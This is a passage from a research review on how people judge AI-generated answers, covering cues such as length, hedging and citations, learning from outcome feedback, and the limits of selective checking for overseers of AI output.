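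In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version stated only the answer and how sure the model was. People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with no explanation. But the long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test favoured no real difference. Longer explanations usually give more reasons, so the experiment can't show whether people responded to the number of words or the number of reasons.

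People also tend to prefer longer answers outside the laboratory. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (*Search Arena*, 2025) collected about 12,650 votes on a public website where visitors asked a question, saw answers from two anonymous AI search assistants and picked the better one. Longer answers won more often, but the effect was about half as strong when the visitor only wanted to look up a fact. These votes are weaker evidence of what people believe than Steyvers and colleagues' ratings, because a visitor may find a longer answer more useful without thinking it more likely to be right.

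Specialists are less consistent in how they respond to length. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed two sets of choices between AI answers to scientific questions. The larger set contained 12,249 choices by 102 researchers, and length had no detectable effect on them. The smaller set contained 169 choices by annotators with PhD-level training, and an answer one standard deviation longer was 21 percentage points more likely to be chosen.

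### Hedging and confident wording

In an early experiment on hedging by language models, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*) gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants trusted the system less, agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. The improvement seemed to come from following fewer of the system's wrong answers, though some overreliance remained. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects in the same direction, and these could have been due to chance.

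Steyvers and colleagues later tested explanations that opened with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Each step down in certainty lowered people's confidence, for all three models and both kinds of question. The wording was unrelated to the model's internal confidence, so a guess could be presented as certain.

The researchers then reanalysed the ratings, keeping only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In these cases, people were better calibrated and told right answers from wrong ones more accurately than people who had read the ordinary explanations. Untrained people can therefore use hedges when they are informative. On the exam questions, participants still didn't choose more right answers themselves, because suspecting that an answer is wrong doesn't reveal the right one. But suspicion is enough for an overseer who only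 has to decide what to check. Other ways of showing uncertainty, covered in the section on warnings and highlighting, may not work as well.

A confident tone can also make people miss errors they have been asked to find. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed five older language models to write either cautiously or authoritatively on tasks such as summarising news articles and explaining how to do things. Crowdworkers then marked factual errors, with instructions to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out refusals.

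| Tone the model was told to use | Answers in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each tone, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% comes to fewer than ten errors and could be chance. The shortfall in the last row is too large to be due to chance. The crowdworkers earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, so they had little reason to look up every fact, much like a reviewer with a long queue.

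Hosking and colleagues also found that more assertive answers got higher marks for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. The crowdworkers may have judged factual accuracy partly from a general impression of quality. When the researchers paired some answers with the wrong question, making them irrelevant but no less true, crowdworkers marked more factual errors in them.

### Citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, answers had zero, one or five citations. Some groups' answers cited relevant web pages, and others' cited random pages taken from other participants' questions. Trust averaged 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 for those with one and 8.17 for those with five. The difference between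 one and five citations was too small to distinguish from chance.

Ding and colleagues have thin evidence for their conclusion that even random citations raised trust. In their regression, a relevant citation raised trust by 0.39 points, but a random one reduced that gain by 0.27, leaving trust only about 0.13 points higher than with no citation. The only direct test covered answers whose random citations people had checked, and people trusted those answers no more than answers without citations.

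The 0.27-point penalty for random citations is also doubtful. The citations appeared as numbers, and participants saw a web address only if they moved the mouse over a number. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. In the other 90%, random and relevant citations looked the same, so most of the penalty probably comes from chance differences between the groups.

Li and Aral (2025) provide better evidence from a larger experiment in *Human Trust in AI Search*. They showed AI-written search results on nine topics, such as gun control and adult vaccines, to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Adding reference links increased people's trust in the results and their willingness to share them. The increase was just as large for participants who saw broken or made-up links as for those who saw valid ones. People who trusted AI results more also clicked more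 and spent less time evaluating them.

Miroyan and colleagues found a similar pattern in the votes on their website, where answers with more citations won more often. For about 800 conversations, a language model also checked whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Supporting and irrelevant citations were almost equally associated with winning (coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27), while citations that contradicted the claim had no clear association with it. These are correlations, so answers with many irrelevant citations may have won for other reasons.

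Hou and colleagues' specialists, who had access to the cited sources, instead preferred answers with fewer citations when other features were equal. In the larger set of choices, having one standard deviation more citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while drawing on a wider range of sources raised it by 1.8. In the smaller set, annotators also penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list, by about 10 points. Readers can see this fault without opening any sources, which is rare for citation faults. These results are also correlational, but they suggest that people who know a field don't simply count citations.

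### Explanations, sources and inconsistencies

Language models usually explain their answers, so a reader might hope to spot a wrong answer by its bad explanation. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this by asking participants to judge whether claims were true, using claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some participants had no help, some read Wikipedia passages, and some read an explanation by GPT-3.5, which reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

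When GPT-3.5 was right, people who read its explanation were correct 87% of the time, compared with 61% for people without help. When it was wrong, they were correct only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people without help and 54% for people who read the passages. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests the wrong ones rarely made them suspicious. Each condition had only 16 participants, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

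In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) began by watching 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 9 of those. They mentioned three things that affected how much they relied on an answer: its explanation, its sources and any inconsistencies they noticed.

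The researchers then tested these features on 308 people. Each participant answered eight two-option questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's answers came with or without an explanation and with or without three clickable sources. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
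|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without explanations or sources, participants followed wrong answers more often than right ones, because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. The changes between rows are more informative. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers by about 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.

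Sources helped partly because some people read them. Participants opened at least one source in 318 of the 1,232 cases where sources were available, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any and 19.5% when there were no sources. Participants chose whether to open sources, so those who did may have been more suspicious or careful to begin with.

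The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. An overseer can't count on that, since in Onweller and colleagues' audit, fewer than half of the pages GPT-5.4 cited supported its claims. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources also made people more confident in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong.

Participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, agreeing with them 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. For example, one of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Kim and colleagues found the contradictions in 3 of the 12 wrong explanations rather than planting them, so something else about those three questions may account for part of the difference.

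In this small set, every answer whose explanation contained a contradiction was wrong, but about seven in ten participants still followed the wrong answer. A contradiction is also harder to see than a hedge or a citation, because the reader has to compare two statements. Few people might notice one in a long technical answer.

### Wrong weights or weak cues?

People could judge AI answers poorly because they give cues the wrong weight or because the cues themselves are weak. Research on lie detection has faced the same question. People do only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths, and a common explanation was that they look for the wrong signs, such as averted eyes.

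Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, used the lens model to test that explanation. Their four meta-analyses covered both the behaviour that makes people seem to be lying and the behaviour that actually goes with lying. People tended to suspect speakers who seemed incompetent (a correlation of 0.59) or ambivalent (0.49). Eye contact was only weakly related to their judgments (−0.15), although people often name it when asked how they spot a liar. People relied largely on the cues that go with real lies, and matching, the G of the lens model equation, was very high. Hartwig and Bond concluded that lie-catchers fail mainly because liars and truth-tellers behave so much alike. On this view, teaching people better cues would achieve little, and questioning speakers in ways that make liars behave differently would help more.

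In *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) report six experiments in which 4,600 participants tried to tell whether people or AI had written personal profiles, such as those on dating sites. Participants did about as well as chance, but their judgments followed consistent rules. For example, they took first-person pronouns, contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human author. These rules were wrong often enough that the researchers could use them to select AI-written profiles that people judged to be human more often than profiles that humans had written.

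The two findings are compatible because they come from different tasks. People have dealt with liars all their lives, but many of Jakesch and colleagues' participants had probably read little text they knew was AI-written. Their near-chance accuracy may also be partly due to a lack of useful cues in the profiles, not just faulty rules. Whether poor accuracy comes from faulty rules or too few useful cues has to be determined separately for each task, and for AI error the answer differs from cue to cue.

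For hedging, Hartwig and Bond's diagnosis fits best. People trust hedged answers less, and in Sadi and colleagues' data hedged answers were wrong more often. Even if people overreact to hedges, they are right to suspect hedged answers more than unhedged ones. But three quarters of the wrong answers in that study had no hedge. Relying on hedges can also mislead people when a developer sets the tone. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, the models sounded sure because they were told to, and their authoritative answers were, if anything, less accurate than their cautious ones.

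Fluency also looks like a weak cue, though none of these studies measured how much people rely on it. Hosking and colleagues found that grammatical and spelling mistakes were too rare to affect the overall quality scores. They also told models to use either complex or simple language, which is closer to a test of style. Crowdworkers marked factual errors about equally often in both (4.4% and 5.1%), while the researchers found fewer in the complex answers (18.6% compared with 25.0%). With samples of about 60 answers each, that difference may well be due to chance. If it is real, the crowdworkers overlooked a slightly useful cue.

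Neither diagnosis quite fits citations. A supporting citation and an irrelevant one look the same until somebody opens the page, so people can't tell them apart however they weigh the visible cues. They could get the missing information by clicking, but they seldom do. Treating a citation as a substitute for checking the source is the clearer mistake. Whether people are wrong to trust cited answers more than uncited ones is still unknown.

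Length best fits Jakesch and colleagues' diagnosis, at least for short factual questions. People tend to trust longer explanations and prefer longer answers, yet in *The Illusion of Progress* the longer answers were more often wrong. That pattern doesn't hold for every model and task, but where it does, people's usual preference leads them to trust the answers that are more likely to be wrong. In the queue of 200 answers with 10 errors, an overseer who trusted long answers and checked the 40 shortest would on average find fewer than one error, compared with about 4 from checking the 40 longest.

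## How well do people learn uncertain cues from right-or-wrong feedback?

People tend to trust long explanations, even though long answers to short factual questions are more often wrong. An overseer might unlearn this habit through outcome feedback, which means finding out after each judgment whether the answer was wrong. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied what people learn from such feedback in experiments on multiple-cue probability learning, in which people learn, case by case, to predict an outcome from several imperfect cues. *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) lists 315 publications on these experiments and similar ones with a single cue.

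### What happens in the experiments

Little and Lewandowsky (2012), in *Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, distinguish two kinds of experiment by their cues. People usually predict a number when the cues vary by degrees, such as bars of different lengths, and usually choose between two outcomes when the cues take only a few values, such as red or green.

Hoffmann, von Helversen and Rieskamp (2019), in *Testing learning mechanisms of rule-based judgment*, ran a numerical experiment with 51 participants. On each trial a comic figure appeared, and the participant estimated, on a scale from 0 to 50, how many small animals it had caught. The figures differed in the size of their ears and nose and in their number of hairs and stripes, each of which had a value from 0 to 5. After each estimate, the participant saw the correct number and earned points for accuracy. For the first 200 trials, before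 the researchers changed the weights, the correct number came from this hidden formula:

catch = 4X₁ + 3X₂ + 2X₃ + X₄

The researchers randomly assigned the features to X₁, X₂ and so on for each participant, so nobody could work out the weights from what they already knew about features such as noses. For example, a figure with values of 5, 0, 2 and 1 had caught 25 animals. A participant who guessed 15 learned that the guess was 10 too low, but not which feature should have had more weight.

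Over those 200 trials, the typical error (root mean square) fell from 9.1 to 6.2. If the cue values were spread evenly, someone who answered 25 every time would have had an error of about 9.4. Participants had therefore learned something, but they were still far from matching the formula, which gave the exact answer every time. Many experiments are harder because the cues are imperfect. Rolison (2009), in *Implicit and Explicit Processes in Multiple Cue Judgement*, added substantial random noise to the feedback to imitate the conditions in which real experts learn.

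The best-known task with two outcomes is the weather prediction task, which Knowlton, Squire and Gluck (1994) used in *Probabilistic classification learning in amnesia*. Participants see one to three of four tarot cards and predict whether an imaginary city will have rain or sunshine. Bochud-Fragnière, Banta Lavenex and Lavenex (2022), in *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?*, gave 22 adults a version with cartoon sea animals instead of cards. On each of 100 trials, they saw one to three animals, touched a picture to say whether the animals preferred snow or sun, and then saw the outcome.

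Two of the animals were signs of snow, one strong and one weak, and the other two were signs of sun. Snow followed on 80% of all trials that showed the strong snow animal and 60% of all trials that showed the weak one. The table shows some of the 14 combinations.

| Animals on the screen | Trials | Outcome was snow | Outcome was sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong snow animal | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Weak snow animal | 5 | 4 | 1 |
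| Both snow animals | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| Strong snow animal and weak sun animal | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Strong snow animal and strong sun animal | 4 | 2 | 2 |

When the strong snow animal appears alone, snow is the best choice, but the screen shows sun on one of those nine trials. The participant isn't told that this was bad luck and not a mistake. Even someone who knew the whole table and always picked the more frequent outcome would see the other outcome on 16 of the 100 trials. Bochud-Fragnière and colleagues therefore scored a choice as correct if it was the more probable one, whatever the screen showed.

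Participants can learn little from a single outcome in such a task. Suppose a participant thinks an animal is equally likely to be a strong sign of snow (80% chance of snow) or uninformative (50%). One snowy outcome raises the probability that it is a strong sign only to 62%, and one sunny outcome lowers it to 29%. After ten trials, eight of them snowy, the probability would be 87%. Participants can learn even less from each outcome when the chances are nearly even. In *Do autistic individuals show atypical performance in probabilistic learning?*, participants predicted whether an art critic would rate a picture high or low. The computer gave each of 16 pictures a probability of a high rating and drew a random number on each trial to decide the rating. For the ambiguous pictures, with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, each rating was close to a coin toss.

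### The delta rule

Psychologists often describe learning from outcome feedback with the delta rule. The learner predicts the outcome by adding up the weights of the cues, each multiplied by its value. After seeing the outcome, the learner adjusts each weight:

change in weight = learning rate × cue value × (outcome − prediction)

The term in brackets is the prediction error. If each cue is coded as present (1) or absent (0), the weight of a present cue changes by the learning rate times the prediction error, and the weight of an absent cue does not change.

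Suppose an overseer with a learning rate of 0.2 starts with no opinion about length or hedging, so both weights are 0. The outcome is 1 if the AI's answer was wrong and 0 if it was right.

| Answer | Prediction | Outcome | Prediction error | New length weight | New hedging weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and hedged | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Long and hedged | 0.4 | 1 (wrong) | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
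| Long only | 0.32 | 0 (right) | −0.32 | 0.256 | 0.32 |

The second wrong answer changes the weights less than the first (0.12 instead of 0.2) because the overseer already partly expected it. The third answer lowers only the weight of length, by 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.064, because it contained no hedge.

Cues that occur together share the credit for a correct prediction. If every answer were long, hedged and wrong, the weights for length and hedging would each rise towards 0.5, since together they would then predict the outcome perfectly. The overseer could learn whether length or hedging was the real sign of error only from answers that had one feature without the other, such as the third answer in the table.

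A cue that the overseer already relies on can also reduce how much they learn about a new one. Suppose earlier long answers have raised the weight of length to 0.8, while the weight of hedging is still 0. After a wrong answer that is both long and hedged, the prediction error is only 0.2, so the weight of hedging rises by 0.04. It would have risen by 0.2 if the weight of length had also been 0.

People show such competition between cues. Hoffmann and colleagues cite 1993 experiments in which Busemeyer, Myung and McDaniel found that people judged a moderately valid cue less predictive when it appeared alongside a highly valid cue than when it appeared alongside another moderate one. Busemeyer and colleagues argued that the delta rule can't fully explain this, because given enough trials it brings the weights close to their best values, and the competition should then disappear. They proposed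 that people have only a limited total weight to divide among the cues.

To test the idea, Hoffmann and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment that used the same formula over 250 trials. Their benchmark was a regression refitted to each run of 50 trials, which can follow any change in a person's weights but doesn't explain it. The plain delta rule's errors in predicting people's judgments were almost twice as large as the benchmark's. A version with a cap on the total weight described most participants best, both there and in the comic-figure experiment.

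If the total weight is capped at 1, weights of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 exceed the cap by 0.5, so each falls by 0.125. If one weight jumps to 2 while the other three are at 0.25, the strong cue's weight falls to 1 and the other three fall to 0. An overseer who learned this way could stop noticing hedges after finding a stronger cue, even if the hedges still carried some information of their own.

Learning by association may also lead people to neglect the base rate. According to Rolison, Gluck and Bower (1988) explained this neglect with a model in which people link cues directly to outcomes without considering how common each outcome is. In a queue with few errors, an overseer who learned this way could know that wrong answers are often hedged but still overestimate how many hedged answers are wrong.

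### Testing rules and remembering cases

People may look for a rule they can put into words, such as "hedged answers are wrong", and test it against the feedback, rather than slightly adjusting the weight they give each cue after every case. This works quickly when the rule has no exceptions. When cues are imperfect, a person who drops a rule at its first failure will soon drop good ones. In Sadi and colleagues' data, 64% of hedged answers were wrong, so that rule would hold for five hedged answers in a row only about 11% of the time. Even a rule that is right 80% of the time has only about an 11% chance of holding for ten cases in a row.

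Learners may also use different rules for different sorts of case. Holzworth summarizes a 1966 experiment in which Azuma and Cronbach found that people given a task with several cues picked out groups of similar items and found a rule for each. An overseer might likewise learn that length is a bad sign in short factual answers without drawing any conclusion about legal summaries.

People can also judge a case by remembering how similar ones turned out, without using rules or weights. An overseer who remembers that three long answers about tax were wrong might suspect the next one. Karlsson, Juslin and Olsson (2008), in *Exemplar-based inference in multi-attribute decision making*, present such memories as a back-up for when adding up cues doesn't work. For example, if answers were suspect when they were long or hedged but not both, no weighted sum would capture the pattern, but memories of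 past cases could.

It is hard to tell from people's choices which of these methods they use. Bochud-Fragnière and colleagues compared their participants' choices with ten possible strategies. For the 20 participants who did better than chance, an average of 6.5 strategies per person passed the usual test of fit. Their accuracy on each combination of animals was more informative. They made the better choice 88% of the time when two animals predicted the same outcome and 69% of the time when a weak animal appeared alone. When the two strong animals predicted different outcomes and only a weak one could indicate which was more likely, they did so 54% of the time, no different from guessing.

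Bochud-Fragnière and colleagues conclude that most people look first at the strong cues and turn to the weak ones only when the strong ones are absent. The 54% comes from only eight trials per person, so participants had few chances to learn those combinations. If overseers do the same, they would ignore a weak cue such as hedging when two stronger cues conflict, even though it could help them decide.

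### Do people know what they have learned?

Overseers who can say what they have learned can pass it on to colleagues and notice when it is wrong. Otherwise, a researcher has to infer it from their judgments.

Knowlton and colleagues gave the weather prediction task to people with amnesia, who have difficulty remembering particular events. The patients improved from 50% correct to about 65%, at the same rate as people with normal memory. They also retained some of this learning over a five-minute break, so they weren't just holding the cards' meanings in short-term memory. The researchers concluded that people learn the task gradually, much as they form a habit, rather than by remembering what happened on each trial. But after about 50 trials, people with normal memory began to do better than the patients, which suggests that conscious memory helps in the longer run.

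*Insight and strategy in multiple-cue learning* (Lagnado, Newell and colleagues, 2006) challenged the idea that healthy people learn without insight. In three experiments, new measures of insight showed that participants had accurate knowledge of both the task and their own judgments. Participants also seemed to use simple strategies that ignored some cues, but Lagnado and colleagues suggest that gradual learning of the kind the delta rule describes could produce the same pattern. Early in learning, a strong cue will have gained weight while a weak one is still near zero, so the person's choices will look as if they followed a one-cue rule.

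The dispute is partly about what would count as evidence of unconscious learning. Rolison discusses two requirements that Shanks and St. John set out in 1994. A test of conscious knowledge must ask about the same information that people used to do the task, and it must be as sensitive as the measure of their performance. Otherwise people may fail the test even though they know what they are doing. Some researchers consider these requirements too strict.

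Later experiments suggest that people use a mixture of conscious and unconscious learning. Li, Fu and colleagues (2016), in *Paired-Associate and Feedback-Based Weather Prediction Tasks Support Multiple Category Learning Systems*, compared learning from feedback with learning from cues and outcomes shown as pairs. Cutting the training time from 7 seconds to 3 left both groups with less conscious knowledge, but only the group that studied pairs made worse predictions. However, Price, in *Distinguishing the contributions of implicit and explicit processes to performance*, cites growing evidence that the weather prediction task also depends on conscious learning. Kemény (2014), in *Self-insight in probabilistic categorization*, notes that adults report relying on memories and rules.

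In eight experiments, Rolison found clear evidence of conscious effort when people learned negative cues, where a higher value means a lower outcome, but not when they learned positive ones. People with a larger working memory (the capacity to hold and use information briefly) also did better. If this carries over to AI oversight, learning that more hedging means more errors may take less effort than learning that more of some other feature means fewer errors.

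### Early evidence for and against outcome feedback

Smedslund ran the first of these experiments in 1955 and concluded that people could learn from several imperfect cues, but slowly and inefficiently, with large differences between individuals. Later results were more encouraging. According to Holzworth, Summers (1962) had ninth-grade students learn from three visual cues that differed in validity. The students' use of the cues improved during the session, and they relied on each cue in proportion to its validity.

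Peterson, Hammond and Summers (1965) compared 57 people's judgments over 200 trials with the best possible weighted sum of three cues. The participants' judgments had a correlation of about 0.73 with the truth, while the best weighted sum would have reached 0.83. The weights participants gave the cues were also close to the best ones.

| Cue | Best weight | Participants' average weight |
|---|---|---|
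| Strongest | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Middle | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Weakest | 0.17 | 0.21 |

Participants gave the strongest cue somewhat too little weight and the weakest too much, but from the 40th trial onwards they clearly weighted the three cues in the right order. They also made errors because they used the cues inconsistently (Rs was about 0.90).

Learning is easy when three cues together predict the truth with a correlation of 0.83, but pessimists about outcome feedback were mostly concerned with harder tasks. Karelaia and Hogarth cite *Negative Effects of Outcome-Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning* (Hammond, Summers and Deane, 1973) as evidence that outcome feedback can even hinder learning when outcomes are uncertain.

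The delta rule suggests one way this could happen. Suppose an overseer already has the correct weight of 0.64 for hedged answers, because 64% of them are wrong, and continues to learn at a rate of 0.2. A hedged answer that turns out to be wrong raises the weight to 0.712, and one that is right lowers it to 0.512. These changes cancel out on average, but the overseer will judge identical answers differently from one day to the next. Someone with the same knowledge and no further feedback would be more consistent and so, by the lens model equation, more accurate.

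Berndt Brehmer argued more broadly in his 1980 paper *In One Word: Not from Experience* that people have biases that prevent them from using the information experience provides. He concluded that we should not have been surprised when studies found that clinicians' judgments didn't always improve with experience. One of Holzworth's entries describes what may be such a bias. In many experiments, people would do best by always predicting the more frequent outcome, but most don't, perhaps because they expect to find a pattern in the sequence. In 1965, Peterson and Ulehla had participants throw a die to produce the outcomes themselves, which made a hidden pattern implausible. These participants chose the more frequent outcome more often than others who saw a sequence prepared in advance.

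Task difficulty may help explain why the two sets of findings differ. In the earlier literature that Karelaia and Hogarth review, outcome feedback helped in simple tasks, such as those with two cues, but not in complex and uncertain ones.

### Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis

Karelaia and Hogarth combined the results of 78 papers from 1954 to 2006, which included almost 320,000 judgments. The papers covered 259 task environments, each a particular set of cues and outcomes in particular experimental conditions. These figures come from their 2007 working paper. The version published in 2008 counts 249 environments.

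| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Achievement (correlation between judgments and the truth) | 0.55 |
| Matching, G (how well people's weights fit the best weights) | 0.81 |
| Predictability, Re (how well the cues could predict the truth) | 0.79 |
| Consistency, Rs (how steadily people applied their weights) | 0.80 |

On average, people weighted the cues fairly well, but they lost about as much accuracy by applying their weights inconsistently as by weighting the cues imperfectly. A formula that applied each person's own weights consistently would usually have been more accurate, achieving 0.64 on average compared with the people's 0.55.

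Matching was much worse with many cues, averaging 0.71 in environments with more than three cues and 0.88 in those with two or three. A later experiment, *An investigation of the role of some person and situation variables* (2017), also found that people learned better with fewer cues, and better from graphics than from numbers. An overseer of AI answers faces many possible cues and has no list of them. The lack of a list may be less of a handicap than it seems, because in environments with more than three cues, people who had to find or assess the cues themselves had better matching than people who received them ready-made (0.80 compared with 0.67), although they were less consistent.

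Professional experience made little difference. Experts had lower matching than novices (0.68 versus 0.83), but they worked on harder tasks. After adjusting for task difficulty, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts were more consistent than novices but no better at weighting the cues.

Karelaia and Hogarth measured learning by comparing the first and last blocks of trials in experiments that recorded both. Achievement rose by an average of 0.18, from 0.41, over about 103 trials. They also examined whether the gain depended on what participants were told. Besides outcome feedback, some experiments gave cognitive feedback, which shows people how they have been weighting the cues, and others gave task information, which shows how the cues relate to the outcome.

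| What participants received | Environments | Achievement at the start | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 10 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Outcome feedback | 99 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Cognitive feedback | 25 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Task information | 33 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

The rows overlap because some experiments gave more than one kind of feedback. The raw gains are also misleading, since people who start lower have more room to improve. Karelaia and Hogarth therefore adjusted for the starting level, the number of cues, the number of trials and other differences, and found no detectable benefit from outcome feedback or cognitive feedback. Task information added about 0.1 to the gain in skill (matching multiplied by consistency), but its effect on achievement itself was not statistically detectable.

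### How people improve when feedback shows no separate effect

People improved with practice, mostly while receiving outcome feedback, yet outcome feedback had no detectable effect. One reason is that practice can make people more consistent even if they learn nothing new about the cues. For example, if matching is 0.9 and predictability is 0.8, raising consistency from 0.6 to 0.8 raises achievement from 0.43 to 0.58. That is about as large as the average gain with outcome feedback, and it requires no information about the correct answers. When the cues have familiar meanings, people may also start with roughly the right idea and need only to apply it consistently.

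The comparison was also a weak test of outcome feedback. Only ten environments gave no feedback, and they came from different experiments, with different cues and participants. With so few environments to compare against, a moderate benefit from feedback could easily go undetected, even after statistical adjustment.

Other evidence shows that people do learn from outcome feedback. In Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment, the researchers assigned the features to the weights at random, and participants had no information about the weights except the correct answers. Their errors fell by a third, which greater consistency alone could not have achieved, because using the wrong weights consistently would not have helped. The same goes for the sea animals, whose preferences nobody could have guessed. But the meta-analysis gives no sign that people learn more from outcomes than they would gain from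 practice and other sources of information.

Learning also depended on how much the cues overlapped. When the cues were strongly correlated, people who had a chance to learn had an average skill of 0.83, compared with 0.46 for people who didn't. When the cues were independent, the chance to learn made almost no difference (0.73 and 0.72). This might favour overseers, because the surface cues of AI answers overlap. For example, longer answers contain more hedging words. But the two groups with strongly correlated cues each included only about a dozen environments, and the comparison was between different experiments.

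### Laboratory cues and hedging

The cues in these experiments predicted the truth far better than hedging predicts AI error. Their average predictability was 0.79, so they accounted for about 62% of the variation in the truth. In Sadi and colleagues' data, the correlation between hedging and error was about 0.18, so hedging accounted for about 3% of the variation in error.

A strong sea animal predicts snow or sun with an AUROC of 0.80, and a weak one with an AUROC of 0.60. Hedging predicted error with an AUROC of 0.56 in Sadi and colleagues' study and about 0.50 in Radau's, so it was a weaker cue than the weak animals, which participants mostly gave little weight. On maths problems in Althoubi's data, the length of a model's reasoning predicted error better than a strong animal predicts snow or sun.

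Detecting a weak cue takes many more cases than detecting a strong one. A careful record-keeper would need about 15 trials to have an 80% chance of detecting that a strong animal is related to the outcome. To have the same chance of detecting that hedged answers are wrong more often, at the rates Sadi and colleagues found, they would need about 230 checked answers. Participants in the experiments that recorded learning had about 103 trials on average.

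Learning to use weak cues also improves achievement less. In Karelaia and Hogarth's collection, average skill rose from 0.51 to 0.71 with practice. If an overseer made the same progress, but all the visible cues together predicted error only as well as hedging did for Sadi and colleagues, achievement would rise from 0.09 to 0.13, a gain of about 0.04 instead of 0.18.

Even that progress may be too much to expect. Karelaia and Hogarth's analysis includes 45 field studies with the necessary data, in which people judged realistic cases. People in these studies were less consistent when the cues were less predictive (a correlation of 0.52). Across all the environments in the analysis, people's matching and consistency were unrelated to how well the cues predicted the truth, but few of those environments had cues nearly as weak as hedging, which lies more than three standard deviations below the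 average predictability. If overseers respond as people did in the field studies, weak cues will lower the best achievement they could reach and also make their judgments less consistent.

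## What can an overseer learn from everyday work?

In the experiments with comic figures and sea animals, participants saw the right answer after every judgment. An overseer with 200 answers and time to check 40 sees the right answer for at most 40 of them, and hears about the others only if something goes wrong and somebody traces the problem back. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) notes that courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers for filing AI-written documents with made-up citations. Those lawyers got outcome feedback, but late and from someone else.

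Laboratory instructions also tell participants what they are supposed to learn. In *Behavioral Decision Theory*, Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) summarize Brehmer's view that experience outside the laboratory teaches less because people may not know that there is anything to learn, what it is, or whether they have learned it. Nobody tells a new overseer to check whether hedged answers are wrong more often.

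### Selective feedback

Selective feedback means learning the outcome only for the cases one chose to check. In 1978, Einhorn and Hogarth used it to help explain why both experts and laypeople remained very confident in their own judgment even though many studies had found that they judged poorly.

A hiring manager, for example, sees how new employees perform but never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done. If 80% of all applicants could do the job, a manager who hired by tossing a coin would see 80% of the new employees succeed, and might well take this as proof of good judgment. In Einhorn and Hogarth's formal model, the outcomes people see depend on how valid their judgment is, but also on the base rate of success, the share of applicants they hire, and any effect of hiring itself on performance, such as better training. Under a wide range of conditions, people with poor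 judgment saw enough good outcomes to become overconfident and stay that way.

A low AI error rate can likewise make an overseer's judgment look better than it is, because most of the accepted answers will be right however the overseer chose them.

An overseer who checks only suspicious-looking answers also can't learn whether they are wrong more often than the others. Suppose 40 of the 200 answers are hedged, and the overseer checks only those 40 and finds 10 errors. The table shows three situations that would produce this result.

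| Hedging is really | Wrong among the 40 hedged answers (all checked) | Wrong among the 160 unhedged answers (none checked) |
|---|---|---|
| A sign of error | 10 (25%) | 10 (6%) |
| Unrelated to error | 10 (25%) | 40 (25%) |
| A sign of accuracy | 10 (25%) | 80 (50%) |

How well hedging predicts error depends on the difference between the error rates for hedged and unhedged answers, and the overseer sees only the first rate. More days of the same routine would add more hedged answers without showing which row of the table is true. The overseer still catches 10 errors a day by following hedges, so the routine seems to be working.

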